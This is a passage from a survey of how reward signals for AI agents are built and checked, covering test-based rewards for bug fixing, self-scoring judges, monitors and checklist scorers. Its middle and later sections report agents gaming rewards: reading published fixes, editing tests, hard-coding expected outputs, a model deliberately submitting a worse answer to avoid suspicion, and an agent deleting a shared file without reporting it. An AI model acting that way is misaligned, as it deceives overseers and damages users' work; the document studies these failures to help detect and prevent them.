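*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take steps they shouldn't on the way to a result. The tasks are mostly industrial data analyses in which one finding can rule out the next step, for example when a gauge is too unreliable for its readings to mean anything. The scorer examines the record of what the agent ran and counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the final report omits it. Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the matching cases where they should have stopped or changed course. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agents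 acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases, so reading the reports alone would miss many of the errors.

Someone also has to write an expected outcome or a script for every task, which *CUARewardBench* (2025) calls too expensive for large-scale training. The original *τ-bench* has 165 tasks, and a newer benchmark in *When Interfaces Speak* applies the same comparison to 1,000 tasks in ten domains. This method suits bookings and orders better than weekly reports or slide decks, which have many correct versions.

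### Reward Engine: testing the checks first

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, from Huawei, had language models write checks for individual office tasks. Suppose an agent writes a weekly report with a completion rate of 92%, but the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists would pass it, and a judge model might too if the report looks polished. A program that recalculates the rate from the source rows would find the mistake. The system builds its checks as follows:

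1. Three model calls draft requirements from the task alone, then revise them after seeing three ordinary attempts. Another call merges the drafts.
2. The system divides the requirements into testcases, which an attempt passes or fails, and rubrics, which measure quality as fail, partial or full. The correct completion rate is a testcase, whereas a clear summary would be a rubric.
3. It turns each requirement into a check, using either code or a judge model that must first locate the evidence. Each verdict comes with a receipt, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". If the evidence is missing or the check crashes, the result is "unresolved".
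4. It tests the checks on labelled examples, repairs them, and then freezes them while the agent works.

Keeping the two kinds of requirement separate prevents good writing from making up for a wrong figure. Because the checks are frozen, a higher score has to come from better work rather than an easier standard.

The labelled examples are of three kinds. For the completion rate, a control case would be a correct report, an error case would have an altered rate, and a boundary case would be a near miss, such as 77%. Other models label these examples without seeing the checks. If a check reads the wrong column, it will disagree with some of the labels, and the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if all the following hold:

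- every example that the old version got right is still right;
- at least one of the newly found errors is fixed;
- no example is left unresolved.

If the old version agrees with the labels on five of six examples, the system will reject a repair that fixes the sixth but breaks the second, even though the total would stay the same. A repair can therefore never lose agreement on past examples. But the labels come from models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure, and the rule also preserves agreement with wrong labels. One example that no version can resolve also blocks all later repairs.

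The researchers used the finished checks to improve individual pieces of work, without training the agent. In each round, the agent makes one ordinary attempt, one with general hints, and one with access to the checks. It can revise the attempt made with the checks up to twice after feedback. Three model calls then rank the attempts. The system keeps the ordinary attempt unless another ranks higher and fails no test that the ordinary one passed. The table gives results on 50 office tasks (WorkBuddy Bench Office) and 104 tasks in simulated work environments (Claw-Eval). "All three" is the share of tasks on which all three runs passed.

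| Work delivered | Office: mean score | Office: all three | Claw-Eval: mean score | Claw-Eval: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 81.1 | 45.0% | 89.4 | 78.4% |
| Always the attempt made with the checks | 81.1 | 56.0% | 91.0 | 87.5% |
| The attempt that the system selected | 82.2 | 54.0% | 91.5 | 83.7% |

Working with the checks made the agent more consistent on both benchmarks. Selecting among attempts was not clearly better than always delivering the attempt made with the checks. Each round also takes many more model calls than an ordinary attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not give the ordinary agent the same number of calls. They also did not compare tested checks with untested ones, so the benefit of testing a reward before use is plausible but unmeasured.

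The checks agreed fairly well with the benchmarks' own graders. In 82% of pairs of attempts at the same office task, the checks did not reverse the graders' ranking. The figure for Claw-Eval was 81%. This measure is generous because it counts ties as agreement.

Using the checks for reinforcement learning would require combining their results into a single number. For the comparison with the graders, the researchers used the share of resolved checks that an attempt passes, but this would be risky as a reward. An attempt with seven passes and three failures scores 0.70. If the agent saved its work in a form that left two of the failures unresolved, the score would rise to 0.875 (7/8). Counting unresolved checks as failures would remove this incentive, but the agent would then lose reward whenever a check broke.

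### When the agent's own model is the scorer

UI-TARS-2 scored its own general tasks. In the Reward Engine experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the agent and the benchmarks' judge, although fixed rules determined most of each office score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that models give higher scores to text they recognise as their own. A scorer made from the policy may also misread the same screens as the policy.

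*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested self-scoring on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. In most runs, language models used checklists to assign rewards during training, and the program measured actual success on the IFEval benchmark.

| Scorer in training | Training steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9 |
| The initial policy | 200 | 73.8 |
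| The policy itself, changing as it trains | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| A separate 20B model | 200 | 82.4 |
| A separate 120B model | 200 | 84.0 |
| The checking program | 200 | 87.2 |

When the policy and the scorer share parameters, an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient. Without safeguards, the scorer drifted towards accepting almost everything. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a verifier that learned only from its own majority votes. Dash and colleagues' safeguards included labelled examples, repeated verdicts and a penalty for leniency towards failed answers. ByteDance's annotated examples may have helped in the same way, but the company doesn't say whether its scorer changed along with the policy.

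A separate scorer can still miss the same errors as the policy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts, and restricted its written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted many of the wrong answers, and a panel of three model families unanimously accepted 55% of them.

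The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it matters less for a capable policy. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. A judge of computer tasks could write down what the final screen should show before reading the agent's account, though this is harder when many outcomes are acceptable.

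Blind spots can spread even if the policy doesn't exploit them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. A Llama model trained with this judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still gave 94% of them correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges also caused it.

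The same study also has the best evidence for self-scoring. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had given before training, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. On average, the resulting model scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of one trained with the answer key. But the votes were not updated during training, which lasted only 120 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run in which the accuracy of the reward fell from 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

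These experiments used short questions and instructions, and none trained an agent that operates a computer. UI-TARS-2 was trained on its own scores without a visible collapse, but ByteDance did not train a comparable agent with a separate scorer, and it measured the scorer's accuracy on one fixed set of 300 rollouts. Using both UI-TARS-2 and hand-written end-state scripts to score rollouts from successive stages of training would show whether the scorer became more lenient, or easier to fool, as the policy improved.

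## Fixing bugs: hidden tests as the reward

Checking an end state works only if someone has specified what it should be. Programmers have often done this already. When they fix a bug in a public project, they often submit tests with the fix to catch the bug if it returns. Those tests can also score an agent that tries to fix the same bug. The score doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, or on a judge model that shares the agent's blind spots.

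### From an accepted change to a training task

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, often linked to a report of the problem, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. To turn a merged change into a task, the Qwen team separates the repair from its tests and restores the old code. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the repair is applied. *The Verification Horizon* describes putting the code in a container, an isolated environment that behaves the same on any machine and has everything the code needs already installed. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. If the script gives the wrong result on either version of the code, an agent revises it and tries again.

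A test must fail on the old code, which rules out tests that couldn't detect a repair, and pass on the repaired code, which rules out tests that even the human repair fails. But these checks cover only two versions of the code, so a script that only looked for a new file would satisfy both if the human repair happened to add that file.

The method also needs a change that came with tests. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from working code instead. An agent removes a feature from a project, describes what the feature should do, and builds tests by recording how the original code behaves. It then loosens any test that requires something the description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. To catch tests that give unstable results, the tests must fail in two fresh containers without the feature and pass in four with it. This produced 5,545 tasks in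 23 programming languages. Training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on them raised its score on DeepSWE, a separate set of repair tasks, from 10.0% to 21.7%.

### All or nothing, or credit for each test

Both of these systems give a reward of 1 only if every test passes. A developer could instead give credit for the share of tests passed, so that a nearly correct program earns more than a useless one. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, compared the two approaches on programming-contest problems, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their partial credit depends on k, the number of tests the program passes before its first failure, out of n tests in all. Their preferred reward squares the fraction:

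reward = (k / n)²

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The training data were the same for all three rewards.

| Reward in training | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All or nothing | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4 | 61.6 |

All-or-nothing reward barely helped. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem pass 5, 10, 10 and 15 of 20 tests before failing. Under all-or-nothing reward they all score 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, k/n, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If that fraction is squared, they are −1.22, −0.17, −0.17 and +1.57, so the update favours the best attempt more strongly and slightly discourages the two middling ones. Fu and colleagues argue that squaring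 keeps the policy from learning to pass only the early tests.

This result may not carry over to repairing bugs. A contest program is written from scratch, whereas a project's existing code may already pass most of its tests. Suppose the old code passes 38 of 40 tests and the reward is the share of tests passed. An agent that changes nothing gets 0.95, while an agent that fixes one of the two failures but breaks three other tests gets 0.90. As long as complete repairs are rare, this reward would teach the policy to leave the code alone. A developer could avoid this by giving credit only for fixing tests that failed on the old code, and only if the tests that passed before still pass.

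Another way to get a useful signal is to keep the all-or-nothing reward and choose the tasks more carefully. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each candidate task four times and kept the tasks it solved one to three times. In the unscreened pool, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, which left about one in seven that could produce mixed rewards. They then compared training on 951 screened tasks with training on 951 random tasks from the unscreened pool, testing on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug repairs. The policy trained on screened tasks averaged 67.1% after the early part of training, while the one trained on random tasks ended at its starting score.

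Screening has to continue as the policy improves. In the main run with OpenHands, one of the three agent frameworks used, the share of groups in which all eight rollouts got the same reward grew from 44.7% to 51.4%. This was mostly because the policy had begun to solve some tasks every time.

### Tests that do not match the request

The tests in a pull request were written for a programmer who knew the project and had perhaps discussed the change with colleagues. The agent sees only the written request. The Qwen team gives four examples of what can go wrong:

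| Request | What the tests check | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "do-while loop", with no further details | Do-while loops, but also two operators the request never mentions | Rejects a correct loop |
| Fix an encoding problem, with details in a private Slack channel | Whether very large index numbers work | Rejects reasonable attempts |
| Code to delete a dataset | The exact wording of a message, including a typing error | Rejects correct code |
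| Stop a crash when an optional package is missing | Unrelated calculations in plasma physics | Can accept code that still crashes |

The first three are false negatives and the last can be a false positive. In all of them, the tests can fail on the old code and pass on the human repair, so the automatic checks don't reveal the problem.

The Qwen team therefore built an agent that audits tasks. It can read the code, run commands and inspect the tests, and it judges whether the request is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The team runs the agent several times on each task and decides each answer by vote. The table shows the precision and recall of the agent's approvals, measured against human annotations.

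| What the auditor sees | Clear request: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 95.5 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| Also worked examples | 100.0 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| Also worked examples and the human repair | 100.0 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

The auditor is good at spotting unclear requests but much less reliable at spotting mismatched tests, because it has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Even with all the available help, about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it approves have mismatched tests.

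Showing the auditor the human repair gives the best balance of precision and recall, but may not give the best training set. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark in which people judged that 47 tasks had matching tests. If so, the auditor approved 37 good tasks and 10 bad ones with worked examples alone. Adding the repair let in four more good tasks and three more bad ones, for totals of 41 and 13.

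Training on audited tasks led to higher scores than training on unaudited ones on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same score on SWE-bench Verified. The audit also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be defective than tasks it usually solved, so a low success rate may mean that a task is impossible rather than hard.

An impossible task mainly wastes computation, because every rollout scores 0 and produces no update. A filter on success rates would remove it without an audit. Tests that accept some wrong patches are more dangerous, because tasks with such tests can have mixed results and pass the filter.

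Ye and colleagues looked for both kinds of error by having an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent read the attempts and compared its own judgement with the test results. They dropped a task if this agent found that defective tests had failed a correct solution or passed a wrong one. Training on 3,000 of the remaining tasks beat training on about 8,000 uncleaned, unfiltered tasks on all three benchmarks they compared. But they had also removed tasks that a model always or never solved. Screening for difficulty alone helped a lot in LEGO-RL, so better tests may explain only part of the gain.

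### Shortcuts to a passing result

An agent can also pass good tests without working out the repair, because the tests examine only the final code.

The Qwen team reviewed rollouts from one of its models for this kind of behaviour. The table shows the share of rollouts with each behaviour and the percentage of those that passed the tests. Overall, 60.0% of rollouts passed.

| Behaviour | Frequency (%) | Passed (%) |
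|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the published fix | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Choosing edits by guessing how the grader works | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Altering tests or their expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3 | 41.5 |

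Only the two kinds of outside lookup were associated with above-average success. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, and concludes that these measures made several of the other shortcuts less rewarding.

That may be right, but the figures mix easy and hard tasks. An agent is more likely to try altering a test when it is stuck, so the low success rate could reflect harder tasks. Group-relative training compares rollouts on the same task, so a shortcut with a below-average success rate overall could still succeed more often than ordinary work on the tasks where agents use it. Comparing success rates within each task would show which shortcuts the reward reinforces.

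### The Qwen monitor

A stronger policy may find shortcuts that haven't been blocked, so the Qwen team added a monitor to the reward. It records the commands, network requests, file edits and final patch in each rollout, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and penalizes any match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, concentrating on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds to the list any new shortcut that keeps recurring.

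The table gives averages over the three SWE-bench sets, as percentages of all rollouts. A "clean" success passes the tests without triggering the monitor.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Success by a flagged shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All successes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Any flagged shortcut, successful or not | 37.76 | 1.31 |

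The monitor almost eliminated flagged shortcuts and raised clean successes by 20 points, but the total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high while clean performance fell sharply near the end.

Clean successes rose when the monitor was used in training because almost every rollout was free of flagged behaviour. Among rollouts with no flagged behaviour, the pass rate was about 61% with the monitor and about 65% without it. The increase is still a benefit if the policy trained without the monitor took shortcuts mostly on tasks that the policy trained with it could solve by debugging.

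However, the monitor that set the penalties also determines which successes count as "clean". The clean score would therefore rise whether the policy gave up shortcuts or switched to ones the monitor misses. The reviewing agent makes the second outcome less likely, but its findings go into the same monitor. The total pass rate provides some independent evidence, since the tests don't depend on the monitor. If the policy had replaced its old shortcuts with equally effective hidden ones, total successes should have stayed near 69%. The drop suggests that at least some shortcuts disappeared, but we can't tell from it how many of the remaining successes are legitimate.

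### Checking against the truth

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of penalties, because the true result can always be computed. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing the test or the problem. A separate program checks the answer against the original problem, and training uses that result only to set penalties.

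Without a penalty for cheating, a 7B Qwen model that had first imitated another model's solutions cheated in more than 96% of its final answers. With a penalty p, a correct solution received a reward of 1, a cheating one 1 − p, and a failure 0. Values of p from 0.25 to 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating faster but damaged the model's ability to solve the problems, and with the stricter wording, correct solutions fell to zero.

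So penalising detected shortcuts can improve real performance. But detection is easy and reliable in this environment because every cheat requires a visible change to a file. The experiment therefore supports the Qwen team's method, though it doesn't test the team's monitor.

The size of the penalty also matters. With p = 0.75, a cheating rollout still receives a reward of 0.25. If the other three rollouts in its group fail, group-relative training gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as without a penalty. A partial penalty changes the update only when the group also contains a correct solution. On hard bugs, where correct solutions are rare, it could therefore leave much of the incentive to cheat in place.

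*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in more realistic coding and command-line tasks, so software can count how often agents use them without a judge model. Testing the Qwen policies on such tasks, before and after monitored training, would provide the missing independent check, but only for the planted shortcuts.

### Closing the routes: LEGO-RL

Du and colleagues relied on prevention instead of penalties. In August 2026 they published the failures they found while developing their training system, with rates measured before they added the defences.

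| Failure | Rate (%) | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5 | Hide the history until grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9 | Network restrictions that the agent can't change |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4 | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5 | Remove the task |
| Grader needs the network | not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
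| Code base is only partly installed | not measured | Report a set-up failure, not a reward of 0 |

The last three failures involve no cheating. If the grader applies the human repair before running the tests, an agent that did nothing passes. If an installation fails and the software records a 0, the policy is penalized for a fault in the environment. Du and colleagues exclude rollouts that end in a crash or similar failure. This removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent framework.

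Preventing shortcuts, unlike monitoring for them, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a command was a shortcut or ordinary work. But programmers often read a project's history to learn why a function looks as it does, and hiding all of it removes this legitimate source of information. The Qwen team deleted only the changes made after the pull request, which preserved the earlier history but left agents something to search.

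With the defences in place, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified with the three agent frameworks rose from 64.0% to 70.4%, from 62.4% to 68.2% and from 57.2% to 66.6%. The higher figures are the best of many measurements during training, so they slightly overstate the gain. In the OpenHands run, the score rose from 63.8% at the first measurement to 68.6% at the last. The policy also became more careful, rereading a file after editing it in 98.1% of rollouts, up from 73.6%.

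They did only one main run per framework and none without the defences, so it is unclear how much the defences improved the final model. They also say the defences cover the failures they saw and may not stop other ways of exploiting the reward.

### Visible tests and hidden ones

A policy can avoid every forbidden shortcut and still write code that does little beyond passing the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure this on 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a full specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test would use all three in one query. The gap is

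gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but the gaps were often large. Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps of 43 to 48 points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, which explained only a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

In the most blatant case, an agent first wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line program that just stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding software chose versions by their visible score, so it selected this program.

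Such exploits were rare. Most gaps came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although they say the agent didn't do it deliberately. Khalifa and colleagues point out that ordinary bugs can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, and they require signs of an exploit before they call it cheating. SpecBench's gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate a program's quality than that agents cheat.

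Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed. The extra tests gave the agent a reason to build the right structure but not the ability to, so they helped where it already had that ability.

SpecBench involves no training. Its agents repeatedly revise one program against tests they can see, whereas a policy learning to fix bugs never sees the hidden tests. Hiding the tests makes it much harder for the policy to store the expected outputs, but doesn't fix tests that check too little, so the policy can still learn that a narrow patch is usually enough.

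### What the training may teach beyond the task

Cheating learned in one environment can spread to others. Khalifa and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the tests. Fewer than 200 of these solutions, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating, but they were enough to make several models start cheating during later reinforcement learning.

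The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among the 7B Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitor classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model had disabled the test in the first environment, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers into its code. Removing the cheating examples before imitation kept cheating near zero throughout the later training and gave the highest rate of correct solutions, so it helps to check training examples for more than whether they pass the tests.

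A model could also learn a more general lesson, to do whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes. It trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face the same task, and any difference in behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

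They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
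|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version was very willing to keep its promise, but mainly when it believed the grader wanted it to. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided more with the grader over users and developers as training went on, even on trivial matters such as quotation mark style. The size of this trend varied between evaluations. The models' preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

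Training to cheat had a stronger effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, while a version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86. This links the cheating itself to a wider tendency to follow the grader. The o3 results can't be attributed to tests in particular, because the run was not limited to bug fixing and nobody repeated it with a different reward.

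If the same tendency develops under a monitor, a low rate of flagged shortcuts may show only that the policy has learned what the monitor punishes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that records how the agent obtained information could catch this, but a check of the final result probably wouldn't.

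### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November, the rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, across all tested models, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

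Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. This harms the user without fooling a test, so its cheating rates don't directly measure how often a coding agent would exploit a test suite.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where an agent must find a hidden string within set limits. Over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used a language model as a monitor to find violations, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's for a comparison to show whether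 newer models cheat less.

How often agents cheat also depends on the instructions and on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A developer whose agents share their work would therefore have to remove detected cheats from the shared record as well as refuse to reward them.

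## Scoring a patch without running it: checklists and learned scorers

To test a patch, a developer has to set up a working copy of the whole project with the right version of every dependency, and do this separately for each code base. The result is also coarse, because a patch that is one line short of a repair fails just as one that edits the wrong file does. Several groups have therefore tried to score patches by reading them instead of running them.

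An agent that runs the program while looking for the bug needs a working copy anyway, so scoring its patch without running it saves the developer only the hidden tests and the time to run them. The saving is larger for a model that just reads some files and writes a patch.

### Similarity to a human patch

An early substitute for running a patch was to reward its similarity to the human patch. Masud and colleagues describe this reward for SWE-RL, a system from 2025. GitHub has plenty of human patches for the comparison. But, as with the function for even numbers, a correct repair may share little text with the human one, and a wrong repair may differ from it by a single character.

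Agents' patches often look very different from human ones. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), a system for fixing security flaws submitted 298 patches, none identical to the reference. On average, the two patches shared only 12% of the lines changed by either one. Some of the system's patches presumably didn't work, but *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares only patches that passed the tests. Those from a system built on Claude Opus 4.5 contained about half of the human patch's lines on average, compared with 78% for a fine-tuned 7B model. These figures suggest that similarity to the human patch becomes a worse guide to correctness as agents improve, though the small model may overlap more because it mostly solves easy bugs with short repairs.

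A judge model can compare what the patches do instead of how they are written. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on either kind of similarity generally improved code repair, and that the judge's comparison worked better. A good judge would recognise an equivalent repair even if it were written differently, but would still need a human patch for every task.

### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist written from the code

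In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) present a method from Scale AI that does not use the human patch. An agent reads the bug report, explores the code base and writes a checklist of weighted criteria. A judge model then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, as in DR Tulu but without half marks or negative weights.

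The criteria cover the scope of the change, its fit to the request, its integrity (for example, not weakening existing tests) and its behaviour when run, which the judge has to infer from the code. Weights range from 1 for a desirable feature to 3 for an essential one.

Suppose one patch for the date library treats every fourth year as a leap year, and another catches the error and returns 28 February instead. With illustrative criteria, the marks might be:

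| Matter | Criterion | Weight | Every fourth year | Returns 28 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changes only the leap-year function | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit to the request | Accepts 29 February 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrity | Leaves the existing tests alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour when run | Rejects 29 February 1900 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The patches score 0.7 and 0.2. A test suite that covers 1900 would fail both.

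Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Two Qwen models each wrote 16 patches per bug. Each scoring method then picked one, and the hidden tests determined whether it fixed the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 judged the patches. The checklist writer could read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the human patch or the project's history. The judge saw only the problem, the checklist and the final patch, because an agent's account of its own reasoning can sway a verifier.

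| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B, solved (%) | Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Direct verdict from a judge model | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

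With Qwen3-Coder, the checklist closed 56% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and the direct judge closed 41%. The difference is 20 bugs out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The checklist's lead is probably real, because it was similar for both models, but its size is uncertain.

Machine-written tests did worse than a judge that only read the patch. The tests have to run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones, and a missing test file scored zero. Writing the tests and grading 16 patches cost about 52 cents per bug, compared with 29 cents for a checklist. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

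The advantage of using a checklist depends on which model writes it and whether that model sees the code. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote checklists from the bug report without seeing the code, results were 4.0 points lower on Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points lower on Qwen3-Coder's. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, it solved only about 45% of the bugs, less than with GPT-5's direct verdicts. The choice of judge mattered less, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, reached 52.6% with Sonnet's checklists.

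### Where the checklist and the tests disagree

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how well the scores agreed with the hidden tests and found a ROC-AUC of 0.886. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer gives 1.

This figure seems to pool the patches for all the bugs, which can make a scorer look better than it is. If patches for easy bugs tend to score high and pass, while patches for hard bugs score low and fail, some of the agreement comes from telling easy bugs from hard ones, which doesn't help anyone choose between patches for the same bug. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* uses a similar kind of checklist and reports a figure calculated separately for each task, which averaged 0.919. That check left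 out the systems whose correct patches most resembled the human ones. The result is encouraging, though patches from different systems are probably easier to rank than 16 attempts by one policy.

Some disagreements reveal gaps in the tests. In the plotting library Matplotlib, placing a small chart inside a larger one and saving the figure with tight margins caused a crash. One Qwen patch avoided the crash by reporting that the small chart had zero size. It passed the hidden tests, but the saved figure no longer placed the small chart correctly. The checklist required the small chart to keep its size and position, so the patch lost marks.

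A correct patch could also lose marks under the same checklist. Three of its criteria require the patch to set the same variable before the same function call. A patch that solved the problem another way could fail all three, even though they amount to a single requirement about implementation.

The researchers checked how often the objections were sound by examining patches for 100 bugs, choosing patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They judged 54% of the failed criteria to be valid, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. In a summary for the company's website, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), they write that when checklists disagree with tests, the checklists are "often right".

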